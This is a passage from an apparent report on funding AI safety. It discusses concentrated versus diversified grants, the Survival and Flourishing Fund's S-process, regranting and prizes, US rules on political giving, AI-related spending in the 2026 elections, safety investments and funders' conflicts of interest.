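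In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Coefficient's co-founder Cari Tuna cites research that led to the birth control pill and to the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries. She thinks a portfolio with one such success would be extraordinary even if its other grants failed. She also says that Coefficient has no inherent preference for risky grants, and that none of its three kinds of AI safety work is sufficient on its own.

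Hits-based giving is a reason to accept risky grants, but not necessarily to make only a few. If each grant has an independent 10 percent chance of a large success, five grants give a 41 percent chance of at least one and twenty give an 88 percent chance. Making many grants is especially useful if one success would solve the problem.

The mathematician Warren Weaver made a much more concentrated bet. After taking over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932, he put about 80 percent of its budget into applying the tools of physics to biology, and in 1938 he named the new field molecular biology. For the first five years, many of the key experiments failed or barely worked. The foundation kept funding the field for about two decades before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. By 1965 work in the field had won 18 Nobel Prizes, 15 of them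 for people the foundation had supported, on average about 20 years earlier.

Weaver believed that money scattered over many subjects would achieve little, while scientists in one young field would make each other's work more valuable. Admirers of this approach want the new AI fortunes used to back a few people like Weaver, each with a large budget, one field and many years to work. They doubt that even billions of dollars a year would create a field like molecular biology if the money were spread thinly.

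Weaver is a biased example, because people remember the funders whose big bets succeeded. Nobody has a comparable record of funders who put 80 percent of a budget into a field that never developed. Weaver also had 20 years, while funders preparing for AGI by 2029 have three.

Preventing disasters differs from making discoveries in a more basic way, because funders cannot choose which threat will arise. A funder who wants a scientific breakthrough can back only the most promising field, since a great success there makes up for neglecting the others. But excellent alignment research would not make up for a pandemic that killed most people. This favours covering several threats and concentrating the money within each.

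The right division also depends on how much money there is. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. With so little money, funders could reasonably have focused on building up one or two subjects. The $1.85 billion expected in 2026 is at least 37 times as much, enough to give several layers the sustained support that Weaver gave to one.

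Coefficient already combines the two approaches. It describes its AI giving as diversified, with no single theory of how to make the transition go well, but most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Its commitments to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI total almost $300 million, or up to 30 percent of what it expects to commit to AI safety this year. Such large grants will look wise if all three organizations do well, but if Resolution's theoretical approach fails, a large part of the alignment budget will have gone to one idea.

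Berger has also begun to question whether equalising the value of the last dollar should be the main goal. Many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its usual standard, but became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped create an organisation. The formula for the $100 million split misses such grants because it assumes every layer already has projects to fund.

Donors can make large bets safer by increasing them in stages. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers $200,000 to $2 million for early work, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to over $200 million for expansion, according to Manifund. Weaver also kept about a fifth of the budget for exploring fields that might come next. A donor with $37.5 million for alignment could similarly give $30 million to one or two strong teams and use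 the other $7.5 million to try methods that would fail for different reasons.

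## Who should choose the grants, and how quickly

After a donor has divided a budget between layers, someone has to choose which teams to fund. Donors can do this themselves, rely on an adviser or a fund, or offer a prize. Donors who delegate more of this work have to place more trust in the people who do it.

### Giving directly or through someone else

Direct giving suits donors who know something that professional grantmakers don't, for example, that a talented former colleague is about to start a project. Its main drawback is the time it takes. A donor who gives $50,000 a year and spends 50 hours on research, valued at $100 an hour, uses $5,000 worth of time. Their grants must do at least 10 percent more good per dollar than a fund's to make up for that.

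In a pooled fund, many donors combine their money and the fund's staff choose the grants. Longview runs one called the Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690, and made six grants. It would not make sense for someone giving $690 to check the budgets and track records of six organisations. Donors who give over $100,000 can join Longview's private funds. Longview shares reports on these funds only with their donors so that it can support riskier or confidential projects, but this means outsiders cannot check how well it chooses the grants.

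Regranting gives individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. It works well for small, urgent grants to people the regrantor already knows. On Manifund, where regrantors decide independently and all grants are public, money can move within days, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. After four years at Longview, John wanted to spend up to six months advising philanthropists independently. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, who knew John's work and had encouraged the application, gave $20,000 and later raised the grant to $50,000. A fund might have needed weeks to learn what Nanda already knew. But people the regrantor doesn't know are less likely to get such a grant. Nanda also published little of the reasoning because some details were sensitive.

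A donor with a large fortune usually wants a personal adviser, but it is hard to find one to trust. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking system, discussed the problem with Austin Chen of Manifund. Results in philanthropy are difficult to measure, and an adviser who diverted even 5 percent of a fortune would take many millions, so rich people tend to choose someone they have known for years. Habryka thinks GiveWell found a better solution by publishing its reasoning so that strangers could check it. He complains that Coefficient has largely stopped doing this, and that people praise Longview too warmly because they fear the money would otherwise never reach charity. Habryka was planning a rival service at the time, so he had a reason to be critical. A donor can test any adviser by asking for the full reasoning behind several past grants, including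 one that failed.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, short for "simulation process", gives a donor several competing advisers, called recommenders. Each recommender estimates how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. The recommenders then discuss their disagreements and adjust their estimates. The donor makes similar estimates of the value of letting each recommender direct further dollars. Software then allocates the money in small amounts, assigning each amount to the recommender the donor values most at that point, and then to the applicant that recommender values most.

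Suppose that two recommenders, Ana and Ben, enter these values for a laboratory, a think tank and a training course:

| Recommender and applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, laboratory | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ana, think tank | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana, training course | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, think tank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, training course | 6 | 3 | 0 |

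The donor has $400,000 to give in steps of $100,000, and values letting Ana allocate successive steps at 10, 7 and 4, and letting Ben do so at 8, 5 and 2. Ana goes first, because 10 is more than 8, and funds the laboratory. Ben would also have funded the laboratory first, but a second $100,000 there is worth only 4 to him, so he funds the course. Ana then gives the laboratory its second $100,000, and Ben does the same for the course. The laboratory and the course each end up with $200,000, although Ana thinks the course is worthless.

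The donor can also see where more money would go before committing it. Another $100,000, for example, would go through Ana to the think tank. Habryka thinks it is very valuable for the donor to decide last, because a donor who finds the recommenders' reasoning weak can still give less or withdraw.

Moving last also helps the donor catch recommenders who misreport their values to get the result they want. If Ana pretends that the laboratory is worthless, Ben pays for its first $100,000, and she can give the think tank $200,000. This raises the value of the result from 15 to 16 by her true values but lowers it from 20 to 13 by Ben's. The software cannot detect this, so the donor has to read Ana's notes and ask why she rated a good laboratory at zero.

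The rules favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In 2024, the fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute even though at least two recommenders publicly opposed the grant (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). To balance this, the fund adds a simulated recommender that averages everyone's values. In the example, an average of Ana and Ben would give the laboratory $200,000 and the other two applicants $100,000 each.

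A recommender's influence also depends on the donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that in 2025 the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, more than the estimated $2 million to $4 million, while the three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million. Tallinn apparently found the Freedom Track recommenders' judgment more useful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.56 million of its $1.61 million through the Freedom Track, so different recommenders could have left it with almost nothing.

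The process is slow and takes a lot of work. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a recommender in the 2026 round, reports that the job took much longer than the promised 30 hours, that buggy software deleted notes, and that many recommenders relied on AI summaries because the applications were long. Some recommenders' curves did not match their views. One implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, until the author objected. The author still guesses that the round achieves over half of what a better system could with the same money.

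Fund staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that the software had kept every edit, so they could restore the lost notes. They also pointed to speculation grants, which a standing group of 30 to 40 people can approve before the main round. The group approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes the Survival and Flourishing Fund six to eight months. Habryka wanted to run rounds every quarter and let recommenders specialise. Lightcone Commons, which opened later in 2026, appears to be the result.

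### When a foundation needs its own staff

The S-process suits donors who want several viewpoints and can wait, but permanent staff can do things that temporary recommenders cannot. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that a foundation can negotiate in private, promise future support, or attach conditions to grants. One person can follow each organisation from year to year. Staff can also identify a project that should exist and look for people to run it. A commenter who does this kind of grantmaking says each such grant takes days, and more often weeks or months, so the effort is easily wasted without a firm budget.

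Foundation staff share a reputation, which is a weakness when they choose grants. Habryka thinks they tend to avoid disagreeing in front of the donor, while S-process recommenders criticise one another openly. He also argues that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they judge. A foundation could reduce both problems by paying outside critics to review some of its grants and by hiring researchers for limited terms.

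Donors can also share a staff. In the Stanford PACS interview, Tuna recalls that most people advised her and Moskovitz to focus on their passions, and that this advice did not help them much. They helped build an organisation that other donors could also use, instead of hiring staff for Good Ventures.

### Prizes and new organisations

A prize is useful when a donor can describe and check the result but does not know who can produce it. Chen thinks philanthropists use prizes too little, and John hoped to bring about the largest biosecurity prize ever. Prizes favour teams that can pay for their work up front. If ten equally good teams compete for $1 million, each would win $100,000 on average, so none has much reason to spend more than that. A donor who wants research that costs $1 million should give a grant instead.

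When no suitable organisation exists, a donor can help to found one. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* explores this idea for the foundation's money without firmly recommending it. The foundation would work like a venture studio, an investor that develops an idea, finds a founding team and works closely with the new company. Only a few organisations would grow large enough to use $1 billion or more over their lifetimes, so the foundation would have to start many. The paper cites Sutter Hill, a venture studio that invested $3.1 billion in 2021. This is evidence that studios can handle such sums, but Sutter Hill's companies can earn revenue from customers, which many safety organisations cannot.

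Pathways AI expects a shortage of founders and of people who can oversee each field, so it would also use the foundation's wealth for guarantees, which can put a lot of capital to use with few staff. One is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product if someone develops it to a set standard. Another is a reinsurer that covers part of insurers' losses from AI-enabled attacks. But an insurer that no longer bears its own losses has less reason to demand safety from its customers, so the foundation should leave it a share of every loss.

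Coefficient Giving is already looking for founders through *Project Tailwind*. It compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors and deposit insurance. Until recently, AI had nothing similar. Chen has started a smaller incubator for software projects, Surplus, and planned to take 10 to 20 founders. Habryka supports Surplus, but says he has advised about two dozen other people not to start incubators, usually because they had never produced valuable work in the field themselves. Before funding an incubator, a donor can check whether the person starting it has produced such work.

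### A layered system of funders

A proposal from 2026 would combine these methods in a layered system of funders. Very small, quick grants would test unusual people and ideas. Specialist regrantors would each handle a modest budget in a field they know well. Large institutions would fund growth in stages, as projects showed they could use more money. Prizes and advance market commitments would pay for results that are easy to specify. Every funder would publish its reasoning and reviews of what went wrong.

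The argument against a single funder is that no one else can fund the excellent projects it wrongly rejects. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects one excellent project in five. A single funder would then leave 20 percent of excellent projects unfunded, while three funders judging independently would all reject only 0.8 percent of them.

But donors who don't coordinate at all waste applicants' time. If 200 applicants each spend 20 hours on an application to each of ten donors, they spend 40,000 hours in total, or more than 20 years of full-time work. A shared application would take 4,000 hours. Having many separate donors also rewards applicants who are good at presenting the same project in different ways.

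Several independent funders are worse than a single funder at stopping harmful projects, because a project needs only one approval to go ahead. If each funder wrongly approves a harmful project 10 percent of the time, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of three will approve it. The best remedy is for funders to tell each other why they refused a project, while each still makes its own decision. Funders can also coordinate grant amounts without merging. In 2023, the Lightspeed programme decided its grants first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took them into account to avoid giving applicants too much.

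The proposal makes a convincing case for variety, but it does not explain who would pay for the shared parts. Every funder benefits from a common application and honest reviews of failures even if others pay for them, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. The largest funder gains the most from them and could pay for them itself.

### What Coefficient gave up for speed

In the spring of 2026, Coefficient Giving reorganised its AI and biosecurity grantmaking to work faster. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Investigations are shorter, and staff have removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above the usual standard. Grants are also larger, and staff encourage strong grantees to ask for more. Coefficient approved the initial $10 million for Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the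 first conversation.

The announcement mentions no drawbacks, but there must be some. Fewer people can now catch a mistake or object to a fashionable idea, and investigators have less time to speak to critics of a project. Larger grants also make each mistake more expensive.

Accepting more flawed grants in exchange for faster decisions can still be worthwhile. Suppose that 5 percent of grants have a serious flaw that the investigator misses, and that each approver catches half of the remaining flaws. With one approver, 2.5 percent of grants are flawed, and a second approver would lower that to 1.25 percent. If a flawed grant achieves nothing but does no harm, the second approver saves 1.25 percent of the money. If the second approval takes a month and the work can be useful for only three more years, the delay loses almost 3 percent of that time, so one approver is better.

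The answer changes if a flawed grant does harm. If it does three times as much harm as a good grant does good, catching it is worth four times as much as a good grant, because the funder avoids the harm and can also spend the money on a good grant instead. The second approver is then worth 5 percent, which justifies the delay. Funders should therefore approve salaries, computing power and training quickly, but keep extra reviewers for work that could make AI more powerful or spread dangerous knowledge of biology. Starting with a small grant also helps, because the team can begin work while the funder investigates further.

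### Signs that grantmaking is going wrong

The most obvious problem is a shortage of grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and most of this money depends on a tiny number of advisers. The essay is a recruitment appeal, but other evidence supports it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked recommenders to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each. A donor can track how long good applicants wait for a first conversation. If the wait keeps growing, the fund needs more staff or fewer programmes.

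Funders who are short of time often rely on one another's judgment. Each takes the others' support for a project as evidence that it is good, although perhaps only one of them investigated it. A grant explanation that mainly lists other supporters is a sign of this. A donor can ask each funder for one important fact about the project that the funder learned from its own investigation.

Applicants also shape their pitch to each donor. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, applications that targeted both fairness and freedom received $10.71 million, more than twice as much as those that targeted only one of the two. Many projects may serve both aims, but it is easy to claim this. A project that describes a different main goal to each donor is a warning sign, which funders can spot by comparing applications.

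Grants that are easy to get attract poor projects. Proposals to the Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from about 120 in 2025 to about 200 in 2026, and its staff worry that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort ones. But a long form discourages good applicants who are busy. A funder may be attracting too many poor projects if applications increase much faster than the number that evaluators rate highly, or if a growing share come from people whom well-informed funders have already turned down.

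Grantees can also become dependent on one funder. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund suddenly stopped speculation grants to advocacy groups. Habryka says about 25 organisations had expected this money, and guesses that the delayed grants totalled $3 million to $10 million. A grantee is too dependent if it could not pay its staff for six months after losing its largest donor. Matching pledges can help prevent such dependence.

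### Choices for three donors

A donor with $50,000 a year to give should normally give all of it to a pooled fund. If the donor knows of a promising project that funds are likely to miss, and it needs $20,000 to start, it makes sense to pay for the project directly and give the fund the other $30,000. Hiring an adviser would cost too much.

A donor giving $5 million a year could afford a full-time grantmaker at $250,000, or 5 percent of the budget, but would then depend on one person's judgment. A better plan is to put $2.5 million through an S-process round, put $1.5 million into an adviser's private fund, and give $200,000 to each of five regrantors who know different fields. If the round and the private fund choose mostly the same organisations, the donor should keep only the cheaper of the two.

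This donor can also use other funders' research for free. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone. The biosecurity group SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the smaller sum or $950,000 of the larger one, and METR would have received $220,000 or $1.21 million. A donor using such a list should ask the organisations what they have raised since.

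A donor with $500 million a year to give needs staff to choose the grants. By its own count, Longview directed over $50 million in 2025, and it began 2026 with ten grantmakers for AI and nuclear weapons, or about $5 million per grantmaker. At that rate, $500 million would take about 100 grantmakers, and the field could hardly supply them. The donor could instead hire 20 people to make $300 million of larger grants, or $15 million per person, and give $100 million to outside funds and S-process rounds. The remaining $100 million could go to helping found organisations ($50 million), prizes and advance market commitments ($30 million), and regrantors ($20 million). The outside funds should get their money for at least three years, so that they can disagree with the donor without losing next year's budget. If the 20 grantmakers cannot find $300 million of good grants in a year, they should save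 the rest for the next year.

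## Political donations and investments

Besides making charitable grants, a donor can pay for lobbying, support political candidates or invest in a company that sells safety products. Donors in the United States have to consider these options early, because some choices about where to put money are irreversible.

### What US law allows

A public charity, or 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code, raises money from many donors, who can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may not support or oppose candidates, but it may lobby for or against legislation within limits. Under the clearer of two tests, a charity may use 20 percent of its first $500,000 in annual spending for lobbying. The rate falls in steps to 5 percent on spending above $1.5 million, and total lobbying is capped at $1 million a year. A charity with a $2 million budget could spend $250,000 on lobbying. Research that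 sets out the facts fully and fairly does not count as lobbying, even if it takes a side.

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. It must also stay out of political campaigns, and a penalty tax makes lobbying impractical. It can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. Each year it must pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets, including reasonable running costs. This minimum is well below the 9 percent a year that average timelines suggested.

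A 501(c)(4) is an advocacy group that may lobby without limit and may support candidates if that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it generally doesn't have to name them publicly.

Political action committees (PACs) raise money to influence elections. An ordinary PAC can give to candidates but may accept only $5,000 a year from each person. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums and must disclose its donors, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. In the 2026 elections, a person could also give each federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election.

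| Where the money goes | Tax deduction | Lobbying | Campaigns | Minimum payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity | Yes | Limited | No | None |
| Private foundation | Yes | Almost none | No | About 5% a year |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Only through general support for charities | No | None |
| 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Some | None |
| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | None |

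Money in a foundation or donor-advised fund no longer belongs to the donor, who received a tax deduction for giving it to charity. If the foundation or the charity that runs the fund paid for a political campaign, it would owe penalty taxes and could lose its tax exemption. Routing the money through a 501(c)(4) does not avoid this, because the grant has to pay for charitable work, and many donor-advised funds refuse to support these groups at all. Donors who may want to give politically should therefore keep some money outside these vehicles, since they can still give it to charity later.

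A limited liability company (LLC) gives a funder more options, though money placed in one earns no charitable deduction. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company chose an LLC for its new fund so that it could shift between forms of giving. If stockholders approve, the fund will start with 5 percent of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, although an LLC would allow both.

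Other countries restrict large political gifts more. Canada and France ban companies from giving to parties and cap individual gifts, but offer generous tax relief on small ones. In Britain, charities may campaign for a change in the law but not for a party, and the law limits how much parties and outside groups can spend before an election.

### What AI groups spent on the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, one of the two networks that dominated political donations, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which draws on federal records, the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million in 50 races. The network said it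 had raised over $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of the difference may be money raised by its 501(c)(4), which doesn't have to disclose donors.

Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. Its parent organisation, the 501(c)(4) Public First Action, had raised over $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million. It stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The network's super PACs had spent $23.3 million in 14 races by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

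Estimates of the total differ. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. The $79 million comes from the same tracker as the $37.6 million for Leading the Future, which suggests that the two sides spent similar amounts. On Gage's figures, the industry's opponents spent considerably more, but their $44.4 million is still only 2.4 percent of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

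Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC, and Public First, which backs AI safety, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan who co-authored New York's RAISE Act, which regulates advanced AI. Public First spent at least $13 million supporting him, more than half of the safety side's super PAC money, and Leading the Future spent over $8 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry kept Bores out of Congress but did not get a friendlier member.

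### What the election results show

Super PACs often publish their win rates, but these are weak evidence of influence. A group that gave small sums to 95 near-certain winners and 5 near-certain losers would see about 95 percent of its candidates win without changing any result. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future was modelled, reported that its candidates won 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that they won all 74 races in which they were already favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

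AI money also went mostly to safe seats once the primaries were over. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was about $5 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) lists four more Republican Senate candidates who lost competitive races with support from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. Public First spent $960,000 on the primary of an Alabama Republican who lost in November, but it also spent $600,000 opposing a Colorado Republican who lost.

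Groups hostile to the industry had better records. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's. If each of Tomorrow Together's races had been a coin toss, its chance of winning all six would have been less than 2 percent. If its preferred candidates had each had an 80 percent chance of winning without its help, the chance of all six winning would have been 26 percent.

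The second assumption may be closer to the truth, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they won both chambers and that at least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. Voters' opinions were clearer in local ballot measures on data centres, where 40 of 41 results went against the industry.

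The results are therefore poor evidence that money from either side changed who won in November. Politicians may still change their positions to avoid becoming a target, though that threat is less convincing after so many expensive losses.

### When political giving is worth more

Many donors consider only charitable gifts, because these are tax-deductible and employers often match them. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, tlevin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that this is a mistake for some of them. Someone in San Francisco who earns $500,000 and can spare $10,000 after tax could give about $17,400 to charity, because the deduction saves $7,400 in tax. With a one-to-one employer match, the charity would get $34,800, while an advocacy group would get only $10,000 from the same donor.

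The deduction has been slightly less valuable since 2026, because donors can now deduct only the part of their gifts above 0.5 percent of income, or $2,500 in this case. If this were the donor's only gift, the $10,000 would fund a charitable gift of about $15,600.

The choice between charity and advocacy depends on how a donor compares with other donors, even though charity looks cheaper for everyone in this position. Suppose two people can each spare $10,000 and only one has an employer match. If the one with the match gives to charity and the other gives to advocacy, charity gets $34,800 and advocacy gets $10,000. If they switch roles, advocacy gets the same amount but charity gets only $17,400. When too many donors make only deductible gifts, advocacy groups struggle to raise money and may have the best unfunded projects.

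A donor still has to estimate what the political gift would achieve. In an example with invented numbers, $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, the candidate's election raises a safety law's chance of passing by half a percentage point, and the law lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. The gift therefore lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. This is the same reduction per dollar as in the more favourable of the earlier estimates for charitable grants, under which $1 billion lowers the chance by one in ten thousand. Charity is then the better choice because charitable gifts are tax-deductible. The political gift would be better if it raised the candidate's chance by 4 points, unless the donor's employer matched charitable gifts.

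Money given directly to a candidate buys more airtime than money given to a super PAC, which is one advantage for small donors. Shortly before an election, broadcasters must charge candidates their lowest advertising rate, while super PACs pay the market price.

For larger sums, an additional dollar is probably better spent on lobbying than on elections. The new Congress will sit for two years, and Hashim (2026) says in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The winners of the 2028 election will not take office until January 2029, and the average forecast implies almost a one-in-three chance that AGI will arrive before then.

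### How political money can backfire

Heavy spending can help the other side. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days in June, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates. Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). In South Carolina, Andrews used her opponent's support as the basis for an insult, "Data Center Darline".

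Political spending on AI safety can also provoke suspicion. Critics suggest that Anthropic supports rules that would help its own business, and voters who dislike technology companies may not care which one paid for an advertisement. Hiding the source of the money makes this worse. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Donors should not make political gifts that they would be embarrassed to see reported.

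Partisanship is a more lasting danger. Hashim expected Democrats to hold up to 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67. Safety laws therefore need Republican support, which will be hard to get if they look like a Democratic cause. Public First seems to have planned for this. Two thirds of its spending supported Democrats, but nearly all of that was for Bores. In its other races, it spent almost three times as much supporting Republicans as supporting Democrats.

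A donor's political spending can harm charities in the same field, even those that stay out of politics. If a donor funds both a research group's study of an AI bill and attack ads against the bill's opponents, those opponents can dismiss the study as part of the campaign, and officials may stop taking the researchers' calls. The harm could spread to groups the donor has never funded, because the field is small and a few donors support much of it. Major funders of policy research should be especially reluctant to pay for campaigns, since they have more to lose than other donors.

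### Investing in safety companies

Companies can provide some protections better than charities can. A business that sells air-cleaning lamps, or software that prevents theft of a model's weights, can fund its growth from sales. If it succeeds, the investor can recover the money and spend it again.

An investment reduces risk only if it lets the company do something it otherwise could not. When a donor buys shares on the stock market, for example to build an endowment, the money usually goes to the previous owner rather than the company. Buying new shares from a young company gives it cash, but another investor might have provided it anyway.

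Suppose a donor invests $2 million in a company that had an 80 percent chance of raising it elsewhere. On average, the donor has added $400,000 of funding. If the donor expects to get $1.5 million back, the net cost is $500,000, so each dollar of cost adds 80 cents of funding. A grant to a charity that had a 50 percent chance of finding the money elsewhere adds only 50 cents per dollar. But if the company had a 95 percent chance of raising the money elsewhere, the investment adds just 20 cents per dollar.

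High expected returns and high impact are hard to combine, because a company that looks profitable will attract ordinary investors. A donor adds most by accepting a lower return, investing before others can judge the technology, or insisting on terms ordinary investors would not ask for, such as a promise to sell to hospitals at cost. Donors can ask the founders which investors turned them down and why. US foundations can count an investment towards their 5 percent payout if its main purpose is charitable and profit is not a significant purpose, a rule that suits investments in companies that commercial investors reject.

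A safety company, like safety research, can speed up AI by making models easier to sell. A tool that finds security flaws can also help attackers. A young company that runs short of money may switch to whatever customers will pay for, which is often more capable AI. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, when the company presented itself as a safety research company. Anthropic now builds some of the world's most powerful models, and people still disagree about whether the investment made the world safer. An investor can ask for limits on what a company may build, but a small shareholder will struggle to enforce them after later investors buy in.

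Coefficient Giving invests in companies because some of the most important safety and biosecurity work happens there. In October 2026 it promised to donate any equity it receives from AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the shares will go to the charity immediately, so that by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps a financial interest in the companies. This is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. The gift's value is uncertain, and it will produce no cash for some time.

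The promise removes the most obvious temptation, to favour policies that raise the value of Coefficient's own shares. However, Coefficient already gives the same charity large sums. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced $212 million for the charity's mosquito-net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the shares later brought the charity $50 million and Coefficient cut its own malaria grants by the same amount, Coefficient would be $50 million better off. It could strengthen the promise by committing not to reduce its other malaria grants when the shares pay off.

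## Conflicts of interest and dependence on AI wealth

Much of the money for reducing AI risk comes, or soon will come, from shares in AI companies. Funders who hold these shares have a reason to be lenient with the companies, and if AI shares crash, many of these funders will have less to give at the same time. Coefficient's promise to give away future AI shares addresses only a small part of these problems.

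### Who holds the shares

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic. In early 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally from its sale, according to a New York Times story quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell, even from tax filings, whether Good Ventures holds any Anthropic stock. The $7.94 billion in total assets listed in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* is from June 2024, before the transfer.

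*Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) put the Anthropic stake at $500 million. Anthropic's valuation did not reach $380 billion until February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and the company went public in November at $1.5 trillion. If the nonprofit has kept all its shares, they are probably worth at least $2 billion, which fits the Times's description of "billions".

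Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. He now says that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, which is hard to explain by financial interest. Moving the shares to a nonprofit removes the personal gain, but the nonprofit will still have more to give if Anthropic prospers.

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, because it controls the company that its wealth depends on. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A 1 percent rise in these holdings would be worth about 40 times that year's grants.

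Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. An agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation to add one director who serves only the nonprofit, and Paul Christiano took that seat in September 2026. The two directors without a company seat cannot outvote the other nine. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, writes that a special class of share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its 26 percent stake. The Foundation could therefore diversify its wealth without giving up control.

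Good Ventures has no staff, as Stanford PACS notes, so most of the rules separating its grants from its donors' interests come from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, including close friends and former employers who overlap with their grants. Coefficient's lawyers can recommend an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Staff may not trade shares on a restricted list. The policy applies to Coefficient's team, and its public summary contains no rule for the donors who fund the grants.

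### Whether evaluators depend on the companies they judge

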